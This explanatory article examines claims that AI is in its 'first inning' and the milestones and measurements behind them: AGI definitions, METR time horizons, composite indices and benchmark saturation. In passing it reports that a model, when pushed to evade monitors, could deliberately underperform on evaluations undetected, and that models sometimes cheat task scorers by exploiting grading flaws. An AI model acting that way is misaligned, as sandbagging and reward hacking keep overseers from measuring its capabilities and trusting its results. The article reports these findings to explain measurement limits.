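# How far along is AI? The "first inning" claim, the milestones behind it, and its effect on forecasts and plans

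## What it means to say that AI is in its first inning

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do work people need thought to do, such as writing, translating, programming, proving theorems and planning. The current wave grew out of large language models, programs that learn to predict text from enormous collections of it and are then trained further to act as assistants. The company OpenAI brought such models to the public when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Investors, executives and researchers have argued ever since about how much of AI's development lies ahead. Many of them borrow an image from baseball and say that AI is in its first inning.

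A baseball game normally has nine innings, so a game in its first inning is at most a ninth, or about 11%, complete. Saying that AI is in its first inning therefore means that nearly all of its development is still to come. The phrase doesn't indicate how long that will take. An inning lasts until both teams have batted and each has made three outs, which may take ten minutes or an hour.

### Who uses the image, and about what

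At a conference in September 2025, Allie Garfinkle of Fortune asked two investors where the AI boom stood (Garfinkle, 2025, *GV's David Krane and Greycroft's Dana Settle break down where the AI boom really stands*). David Krane, who heads the venture-capital firm GV, answered, "Third pitch, top of the second inning, driving at Formula One speeds". Dana Settle, a cofounder of the investment firm Greycroft, said it was at the "very, very, very beginning". She compared it to the days of AOL, which brought many Americans online in the 1990s, but said AI is moving much faster.

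Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, placed AI further along in May 2026. "This is 3rd inning, 1 out in a 9-inning game", he said on a podcast, according to Phillips (2026), in *Wedbush's Dan Ives*. At that point, 13 or 16 of the game's 54 outs have been made, depending on which side is batting, or 24% to 30%. In August Ives said that the AI revolution was only 10% to 15% complete, as Financial Express reported in *'Only 10-15% through AI revolution'*. That would be the end of the first inning or the top of the second. He may have meant both figures loosely and never compared them.

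Others say AI has not even reached the first inning. *We're Still in the Parking Lot of the AI Buildout* (2026), a post from the venture-capital firm Mayfield, describes the crowd as only just arriving at the ballpark. At a January 2025 roundtable held by Tech Field Day, an organiser of technology events, participants' suggestions ranged from "Wiffle Ball", a garden version of the game played with a plastic ball, to "batting practice". They likened AI to the early personal computer, impressive but still far from being widely and easily used.

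Most of these speakers invest in AI companies or advise people who do, and investors who already own shares have a reason to believe that AI is at an early stage. Phillips, who concludes from Ives's remark that most of the game is still ahead, says he has held stock in the chipmaker Nvidia for over 15 years. This interest doesn't make the claim false, but it helps explain why the inning count so often refers to the market's spending and future revenue, when a listener may think it refers to what the machines can do.

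The phrase sometimes describes research on AI rather than AI itself. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* uses it for studies of AI's effect on jobs, which the article describes as inconclusive. Jed Kolko of the Peterson Institute for International Economics presented the same conclusions in March 2026 at The Hamilton Project's *AI + work* event. Someone who saw only the headline could easily mistake it for a claim that AI is at an early stage.

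Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, instead described AI as being at halftime in a 2025 essay, *The Second Half*. In his account, researchers spent the first half inventing training methods and proving them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The methods brought more prestige than the benchmarks. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had more than 160,000 citations when Yao wrote, against about 1,300 for the workshop report behind its main benchmark. Then researchers arrived at a general recipe, which is to train a model on a huge amount of language, scale it up, and let it reason before it acts. Models built this way now beat new benchmarks soon after they appear, so in Yao's view the scarce skill is now choosing what AI should do and how to measure it. As evidence, he notes that AI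 had beaten champions at chess and Go and outscored most people on the bar exam, yet the economy, judged by GDP, had hardly changed.

Unlike Krane's inning, Yao's "half" marks a change in the kind of work that researchers do. Yao doesn't imply that the second half will be as long as the first or that AI is halfway to any particular goal, so a person could agree with the whole essay and still believe that AI is in its first inning.

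### Capability, diffusion and who leads the research

Behind the various counts lie at least three separate quantities.

Capability is what AI systems can do under good conditions. Researchers track it mainly through frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. To say which inning capability is in, a speaker has to compare it with something, commonly either human ability or the limit of what any machine could ever do. The human benchmark is often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions differ. A system that had just matched people at all intellectual work would be at the end of the game on the human scale, but might still be in the first inning on the other.

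AI could fairly be called "early" in 2026 if judged by diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms and people. Abhas Ricky of the software company Cloudera had diffusion in mind when he spoke of "the early innings of AI" in October 2026, in IT Brew's *At Cloudera conference, enthusiasm and trepidation over AI* (2026). He went on to talk about business processes that companies had yet to rebuild. The Mayfield post uses a related measure, the share of a company's core applications that runs on GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation. It reports that technology chiefs describe this share as "very small". The Brookings article cites a Census Bureau survey in which fewer than one US firm in five used AI in any capacity, and adds that earlier technological revolutions took years or decades to show up in economic data.

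The remaining quantity is how long people will keep leading AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own staff and tools, estimates that its AI agents completed 46% of research tasks worth two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23% in March, while people remained central. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the human-led period may end in less than a year, based on an extrapolation he calls naive. If he is right, human-led research is in its last innings, which would be compatible with almost any view of diffusion and with large gains in capability still to come.

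One person can therefore call AI both late and early in the same conversation without contradiction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, did roughly this in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. An exponential is growth by a constant factor in each period. Amodei bases his claim on the observation that models improve predictably as developers add more data and more training compute, the total calculation used to make a model. He said models had gone from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student and were beginning to do doctoral and professional work. He gave 90% odds that there would be "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and expected AI to handle software engineering from end to end in one or two years. He had doubts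 about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery.

Amodei was more patient about how fast AI would spread. He described its diffusion as another fast exponential, one that follows gains in capability and has its own limits. A lone developer can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at once, but a large enterprise adopts it many months later because it has to go through legal, security and compliance reviews first. He expected AI to spread faster than any earlier technology but "not infinitely fast".

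Patel raised a good objection. He suggested that people use diffusion as an excuse when a model can't do something. An AI worker should be easier to hire than a human, because it can read a company's files in minutes and a firm that has vetted one copy can hire a thousand more. Yet companies still pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, by his figure. If AI could do those jobs, he argued, companies would already be employing it. The obstacles Amodei cited, such as legal review, easily explain a delay of months but would be a much weaker explanation for a delay of ten years. Capability and uptake are therefore separate measures but not independent ones, because slow uptake becomes better evidence of weak capability the longer it lasts.

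### Speed and distance

Krane's early inning and very fast car stand for two ideas that people often confuse, how far AI has left to go and how fast it is moving. Steve Newman, a software engineer, separated them in late 2024 in the Second Thoughts essay *AI is Racing Forward*. The usual argument, he observed, is between people who see AI as a speedboat crossing a lake and people who see it as a rowboat with a tired occupant, and they disagree only about speed. Newman instead compared AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, because he thought progress was astonishingly quick but AGI, which he loosely defined as AI that can do anything people can do, was still a long way off.

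He thought the ocean was wide because people tend to test AI on tasks that are easy to score. These tasks need little outside context and have a clear right answer, which also makes it easy to train an AI on them. The bar exam is one such task, unlike the practice of law. He imagined a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems likely to win everything until somebody notices that it has never entered an event with an opponent, a teammate or physical contact. Observers who count only its medals would badly misjudge how far it still has to go, even if they had timed it accurately.

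One reader commented that the essay's examples were weaker than its argument. Newman had listed managing a room of third-graders, troubleshooting an underperforming team and reminiscing with an old friend among the things AI could not do. The reader thought a model might manage decently if given the team's email or years of messages between the friends, and that it lacks access and authority in those cases. If that is correct, part of the distance Newman described is a matter of diffusion rather than capability. Newman also thought AI was probably several breakthroughs away from playing the leading role in its own improvement. Anyone who makes that claim now has to account for agents that finish nearly half of OpenAI's shorter research tasks. But Newman's distinction between speed and distance still holds. The time left depends on both, so a doubling of speed gives little reason for comfort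 or alarm if the estimate of the distance could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### The missing ninth inning

Baseball fans can tell how far along a game is from the inning because the rules set the number of innings in advance, with extra innings only if the score is tied. The share of progress made in AI would be the amount achieved divided by the total, but it can't be calculated because nobody has agreed on a total.

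In February 2026 Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, wrote that he believed AI was in its second inning, though a year earlier he had thought it was in its third, as Gairola (2026) reported in *Gene Munster Reckons AI Is In its 2nd Innings Not 3rd*. AI had not become less capable or less common in that year, so Munster must have changed his idea of how long the game is. Moving from the middle of the third inning to the middle of the second implies a game at least two-thirds longer than before, even if AI had made no progress in between. In the same round of comments, he said that a breakthrough in AI's usefulness was perhaps six to twelve months away and that heavy capital spending would continue for five to ten years. Unlike the inning, those two predictions have dates, so later events can prove them wrong.

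The inning depends on the scale used to measure progress as well as on the endpoint. Suppose some ability has doubled ten times and everyone agrees that the end is ten doublings away. Counting doublings puts AI exactly halfway, in the middle of the fifth inning. Measuring the ability itself puts it at 1/1,024 of its final size, or about 0.1%, which is the very start of the first inning. Both calculations are correct. The same arithmetic can reconcile Krane with Amodei. A quantity three doublings from the end is at an eighth of its final value, which is in the second inning, but if each doubling took four months, it would reach the end within a year.

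Even people who agree on what to measure may measure it in different ways. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. His estimate from benchmark results was 33 times the one from OpenAI's internal research work.

Forecasters avoid part of the problem by estimating when a named event will happen instead of what fraction of the progress is complete. They usually report the median, the date that the event is equally likely to come before or after. A median can be badly wrong, and rewording the event can shift it by years, but the event will either have happened by that date or not. An inning count can be equally definite if the person using it specifies the endpoint and the units, for example with a particular definition of AGI or a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task,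 measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a stated success rate.

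## The milestones used to judge how far AI has come

People who say which inning AI is in usually take the endpoint from a named stage, such as AGI, and the unit of progress from a measurement, such as the time horizon. Named stages describe things people care about, like whether a machine could do their job, but they rarely come with a test. Measurements give precise numbers, but a model can get a top score on one and still be poor at work that looks similar.

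### AGI and the argument over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of its mission, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two requirements: the system must be capable across many kinds of work and must do that work without a person directing each step. The charter doesn't specify which humans to compare with, whether manual work counts, or how to weigh a surgeon's hour against a clerk's.

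OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) takes its title from the words with which Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended a press briefing. Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI didn't formally make the claim in its launch materials. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

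Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, also called Astra AGI, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* pointed out that he had already said in March that AGI had been achieved. Huang and Brockman appear to disagree by about half a year on when AGI arrived, which suggests they define it differently. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, disputed that Astra is AGI at all, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that month. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test on which Astra had a nearly perfect score, objected more cautiously. It said the result didn't prove AGI because the test takes place in closed environments with fixed rules, unlike the real world.

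OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores that offer a partial check on whether the model meets the charter's definition. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps. OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 53.6% and 18.1%. The gain on AutomationBench is large, but both of Astra's scores fall well short of 100%. The post gives no human score for either benchmark, so the results can't show whether Astra outperforms people. Showing that would require comparing it with human workers across a broad sample of paid jobs, which the post doesn't do. Brockman's claim is a personal judgement, and he presented it as one.

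### Scales with several levels

A scale with several levels avoids the all-or-nothing question. In July 2024 Rachel Metz of Bloomberg reported, in *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving*, that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale with five:

1. Chatbots, which hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
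3. Agents, which take actions for a user.
4. Innovators, which help with invention.
5. Organizations, which do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI told its staff that it was then on the first level and close to the second.

None of the levels came with a published test. By late 2026, one could reasonably place OpenAI's models on the fourth level, at least in mathematics. For more than a decade, the best known result was that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart. Mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra then helped lower it to 186. That would ordinarily count as help with invention. But the same model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests third-level work. The levels suggest a fixed order of difficulty, but AI has not progressed in that order.

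In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed a more precise scheme, which rates systems on both how well they perform compared with people and how general they are. A narrow system does one task or a small set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example given in 2023 |
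|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | The protein-folding system AlphaFold |

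Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its competitors at the time in the first level of the general column and left the higher levels empty.

The scheme can rate AI as Superhuman at chess but only Emerging overall. Rating a current model overall is harder, because it requires knowing how the model ranks against people on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues left building such a benchmark to later work. The ranking can be guessed for a few tasks. Astra, for example, needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels in one set of unfamiliar games, which would probably make it at least Competent at those games. Comparable figures for office work, teaching or management are much scarcer. The overall rating also depends heavily on who chooses the tasks, because today's models would rate high on a list full of exam questions and low on a list of month-long projects.

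### AI that does AI research

Some forecasters care less about the whole economy than about one industry, AI research itself, because AI that can do this work might speed up everything after it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out a ladder of such stages. AI Futures Project is a forecasting group, and its ladder has three main rungs:

- An Automated Coder (AC) can do all of the coding at a leading AI company, replacing the entire coding staff. One can also put this as a choice: the company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code.
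- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all of the research as well, which makes the human researchers obsolete. Given the choice, a company would pick it over a team of the world's best researchers working without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work. This is the closest of the three to AGI, but far stricter than OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to beat humans only at most valuable work.

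A SAR differs from an AC in research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The group defines stages above SAR by extrapolating from the range of human skill. Its "superintelligent AI researcher" is twice as far above the best researcher at a leading company as that person is above the company's median researcher. This definition requires a unit of research skill, and researchers have not agreed on one.

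OpenAI's description of its own work in September 2026 falls well short of a SAR and probably short of an AC. The company announced it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every eight hours of human labour, but that the agents rarely did high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and assessed the results. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

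No company will dismiss its engineers to find out whether it has an AC, so people will have to infer the answer. The engineers' jobs are also changing. Someone who used to write code and now directs four agents might count as coding staff or as a manager, and the date of the milestone could depend on which. The last milestone is the least reliable, because the group calls its own translation from research ability to general ability very rough, and an AI could qualify as a SAR while being hopeless at other work, such as courtroom advocacy.

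### OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

OpenAI has thresholds for this kind of ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding on safeguards. In the April 2025 version, a model is "High" for AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The next threshold, "Critical", requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. High is a lower bar than AC because an assistant doesn't replace anybody. Anthropic has a comparable threshold in its safety policy.

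In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, rated none of them High. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and that its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol does not. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model at that level OpenAI has released to the public.

The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes five tests from the card's section on self-improvement. OpenAI groups them into two stages. In the first, the model has to find out why OpenAI experiments failed by reading their code and logs. It also has to write a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing program does. In the second, it tries to reduce the time it takes to train a small language model to a set accuracy, improve a trained model within a fixed budget, and build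 models from competition data. OpenAI then ranks the models built from competition data against reference solutions.

Zvi calls the jump on the small-language-model test huge, but notes that other scores fell and would like more curiosity about why. He doesn't think the five tests give a great picture by themselves, but he thinks they suffice when combined with what OpenAI's staff have learned from using the model. That seems right, and it means the finding rests partly on experience that outsiders can't inspect. The tests measure whether a model can finish certain tasks, so OpenAI has to judge what the results imply about how much more researchers get done, which is what the threshold concerns. The company has some reason to avoid the label, since it brings closer monitoring, and Zvi gives OpenAI credit for accepting it.

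Test results are also harder to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI saw this mainly in tests where it had instructed the model to evade, so the finding isn't evidence that ordinary scores are too low. But it does make a failed test weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.

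### How METR measures a time horizon

The most quoted measurement of AI's progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They measured tasks by the time a skilled person needs to complete them, because they wanted a unit that would still be meaningful after any particular benchmark had become too easy.

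METR starts with a collection of tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task's length is the time skilled people take to do it, which ranges from a few seconds to many hours. METR averages the times of the people who succeed, and for some tasks it estimates the length instead. A model then attempts each task, usually several times, and METR records how often it succeeds.

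Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks. METR describes the decline by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time, β sets how steeply success falls, and *H* is the time horizon. When a task is as long as the horizon, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 1/2, which is why METR's headline number is called a 50% time horizon.

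Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6 (both invented for the example). The curve gives it a 77% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 23% chance of completing a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is only about 48 minutes. Someone who needs reliable work would therefore describe this model very differently from someone who can discard half its attempts.

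The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It doesn't measure how long a model can run unattended, and a model may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes. The human times also depend on who does the work. In one check, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a body of code as the people who maintained it. METR's times are closer to a capable newcomer's than to those of an employee who knows the project, so a "four-hour task" may take that employee less than an hour.

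METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In March, METR corrected its modelling, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it gave only a lower bound, 16 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

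METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Locating the 50% point on the curve requires failures as well as successes. When a model solves nearly every task, that point lies beyond most of the data, and its estimated position depends on a handful of very long tasks. One faulty task, or a slightly different assumption about the shape of the curve, can then move the horizon by many hours. More long tasks would fix this, but someone has to spend days on each one to establish its length.

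Cheating has made the results even harder to interpret. A model sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. An evaluator could count such a run as a success, count it as a failure, or discard it. In June 2026, METR reported three separate values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated the cheating, and did not consider them robust. The right treatment depends on the purpose. In a forecast of useful work, a cheated run is a failure, but it is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly.

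### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams. Developers test their models on different benchmarks, so a plain average would reward those who picked the easy ones.

Every model gets one number for capability, *C*, and every benchmark gets one for difficulty, *D*, and another, *a*, for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is:

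score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch then finds the set of numbers that best fits all the known results. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on the same scale, as long as other models connect their tests. For example, if an old model and a newer one both took test X, and the newer one and today's best both took test Y, the old model can be compared with today's best.

Epoch's scores put GPT-4 at 125.8, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) at 142.3, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so its zero point is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale, and Astra's 11% higher score doesn't mean it is 11% more capable than GPT-5. Differences between scores are meaningful because, under the formula, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by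 a constant. The scale has no maximum, so nobody can use it to work out which inning AI is in.

A single number also hides how a model's abilities vary across tasks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 includes the company's own version of the index, and Zvi notes that Astra and Sol score very close to each other on it. Yet the two models differ clearly on several other tests, and OpenAI rated only one of them High for self-improvement. Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 score nearly the same on Epoch's original index.

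A composite score also depends on which tests it includes. The company Artificial Analysis publishes a rival composite, the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra used version 4.1.1 of that index, on which Astra scored 61.2 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Four days after the launch, Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3, and the two models tied at 53, though neither had changed.

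### How quickly tests run out

Composites depend on their component benchmarks, which quickly stop being useful. Once the best models score close to 100%, researchers call a benchmark saturated because it can no longer distinguish between those models or measure further progress.

FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of unpublished mathematics problems, and Tier 4 contains the hardest, which are research-level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch issued a corrected version after finding errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it. The model later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

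The 5% and the 97.6% come from different sets of problems, so the difference between them doesn't cleanly measure improvement. Errors in Epoch's answer key may have caused some of the early failures by marking correct solutions wrong. It is safer to compare scores within the corrected set, where models had already solved most of the tier before Astra: Claude Opus 5, from July, scored 73.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 87.8%.

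Each environment in ARC-AGI-3 is a small game that the model has never seen. It gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Human testers solve essentially all of the games. Scores rose quickly, from 0.5% for the best frontier model when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026 to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July.

Astra has two scores because the Foundation ran it on two harnesses. A harness is the software that presents the task to a model and passes its moves along. The standard harness removes the model's reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies compete on equal terms, and Astra scored 62.7% on it. Astra scored 99.9% on the other harness, called a provider adapter, which lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard rightly insists that anyone who quotes the higher score should mention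 the setup. OpenAI's launch table lists 99.9% beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and explains the harness in a footnote. Astra's like-for-like lead is about two to one, rather than the more than three to one those figures imply.

The 99.9% is still a real score. OpenAI says the adapter changes two settings to match real-world use more closely and doesn't target ARC-AGI-3. Astra retains its own reasoning when people use it, so the higher figure is arguably the better guide to what they can expect, though the lower one is better for comparing companies. By either figure, AI went from failing almost all of the test in March to solving more than half of it by September.

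A saturated benchmark can also overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen those flaws in their training data, so it built a second version from flaws found between June and August 2026. On that version, Astra scored 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because the new flaws may be harder to exploit. But the original scores made the two models look much closer in ability than the new test suggests.

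AI models still score well below the maximum on many tests. Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, below Claude Fable 5's 63.8%. It scored 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, one of OpenAI's science and health tests. It is hard to guess from the scores how long models will remain below the maximum. Terminal-Bench Science scores rose from 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 64.6% for Astra in a single generation, while LifeSciBench scores rose only from 59.9% to 60.3%.

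### An inning count, worked through

Time horizons are measured in minutes and hours, so they allow the calculation that the ECI doesn't. The following illustration, which is not a forecast, starts at GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, uses the 16-hour lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview as the present, and sets the end of the game at a task that would take a skilled person a work-year, or 2,000 hours.

Measured in hours, AI is 16/2,000 of the way, or 0.8%, which is very early in the first inning.

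Measured in doublings instead, AI has come 54% of the way from GPT-4's horizon to a work-year, which is late in the fifth inning. Sixteen hours (960 minutes) is 274 times GPT-4's horizon, or 8.1 doublings. A work-year is about 34,300 times GPT-4's horizon, or 15.1 doublings.

Choosing a nearer endpoint also changes the inning. If the endpoint is a work-month of 167 hours, which is 11.5 doublings from GPT-4, AI has covered 71% of the doublings and is in the seventh inning. Measured in hours instead of doublings, it would be 9.6% of the way there and still in the first inning.

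| Endpoint | Counted in hours | Counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 0.8%, first inning | 54%, fifth inning |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 9.6%, first inning | 71%, seventh inning |

The starting point also matters, but only when progress is counted in doublings. Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of GPT-2 (2019) at about two seconds. Counting from there, AI has made 14.8 of the 21.8 doublings needed to reach a work-year, which puts it in the seventh inning instead of the fifth. Measurement errors matter much less. METR's correction of up to 20% changes the count by about a third of a doubling, or a fifth of an inning. If Mythos Preview's true horizon were 32 hours instead of 16, the count to a work-year would rise by 0.6 of an inning, into the sixth.

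For planning, the number of doublings left is more useful than the inning because it converts into time. A work-month is 3.4 doublings away and a work-year is seven. If the horizon doubles every four months, as some recent estimates have it, it would reach a work-month in about 14 months and a work-year in about 28. At the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues originally measured, it would take about two years to reach a work-month and four to reach a work-year.

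A model with a work-year horizon would succeed half the time on year-long tasks of the kind METR can score automatically. Even a correct date for that milestone wouldn't be a date for AGI or for an Automated Coder. Someone would still have to decide what length of task, at what success rate, would let a company do without its programmers. AI Futures Project has to make such a guess in its model, and its date for an Automated Coder depends on that guess.

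## Why some observers hold that AI is still at an early stage

People who agree that AI is at an early stage can expect opposite things from the next five years. Some expect such large and rapid gains that today's models will soon look primitive. Others think human-level AI is distant, or that even very capable AI will take decades to change how most people work. They can disagree even when they accept the same measurements. Someone who trusts the trend in time horizons expects that within a few years AI will complete tasks that take a person a working year, while a sceptic may doubt that success on automatically scored tasks will ever translate into the ability to do a year of real work.

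### The case for large gains ahead

In July 2026, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy and a co-author of the White House's AI Action Plan, argued that large gains were still to come. He said that the AI industry was in a period of rapid progress, and that people had been declaring models "good enough" too soon ever since GPT-4.

Whether a model is "good enough" depends on what its users need. A company whose current model does everything it needs has little use for a better one and can wait for prices to fall. In a July 2026 Mint newsletter, the writers came close to saying this about the whole market. They noted that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had narrowed the gap with the best commercial ones while the cost of running models kept falling. They expected companies to compete less on benchmark scores and more on how well they understand people's routines, workplaces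 and preferences.

Results since then mostly support Ball. People judge whether a model is good enough by the tasks they already give it, which rarely include tasks they expect it to fail. Few people in 2023 would have given GPT-4 an afternoon of research work, so few would have noticed that it couldn't do it. OpenAI's agents now finish nearly half of such tasks. Two months after the Mint newsletter, GPT-6 Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench. But the same upgrade added less than half a point on LifeSciBench, so a user with that sort of work could reasonably have kept the older model. Whether a model is good enough depends on the task, and Ball's general claim holds only while there are valuable tasks that current models fail and future models will be able to do.

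More compute is one reason to expect such gains. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of his company's Grace Blackwell units and that another 400,000 GPUs would come into operation, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). Huang sells the chips, but if Amodei is right that models improve predictably with data and compute, hardware on that scale should produce better models even without new ideas. At a given price per chip, each doubling of compute costs twice as much as the last, so this growth can continue only as long as somebody is willing to pay for it.

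The other reason is that researchers may still find new methods. Steve Newman pointed out in his Second Thoughts essay that OpenAI's o1, which sustains a long chain of reasoning before it answers, required a new approach to training and not only greater scale. Another discovery of that size would add to any gains from more compute. A stall in scaling might even make such a discovery more likely, because companies would then have large research staffs and budgets to devote to finding something else.

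Newman drew nearly the opposite conclusion from o1. He thought AGI would probably take several more breakthroughs like it, and that researchers might have to reach the limits of the current approach before they could tell what was missing. He gave long-term memory as an example of an ability that might not come from scaling. He expected people to recognise other weaknesses only when they saw "Claude 5 or o3" do something astonishing and still fail to write a tightly plotted novel.

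Undiscovered methods can therefore be a reason to expect either large gains or delay, depending on how long they take to find. OpenAI released o1 21 months after GPT-4. If each breakthrough took that long, four more would take seven years, but one interval is very little evidence. AI could also shorten the wait by helping with the search.

Ball has an interest in the argument. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported on June 18 that he would lead a new OpenAI team called Strategic Futures, and the think tank where he worked gave July 6 as his first day. A company that sells the most capable models gains when customers believe the cheaper ones aren't good enough. Axios also describes Ball as a vocal critic of the AI industry. Readers can check his claim without trusting him. If customers stop paying extra for the newest models, the people who said cheaper ones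 were good enough will have been right.

### Language models and the physical world

Yann LeCun also thinks most of AI's development lies ahead, but he expects it to come from a different kind of system. He received the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025. He then founded AMI Labs to build world models, which predict how an environment will change and what an action would do to it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. In October 2026, he told an audience in Seoul that these models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

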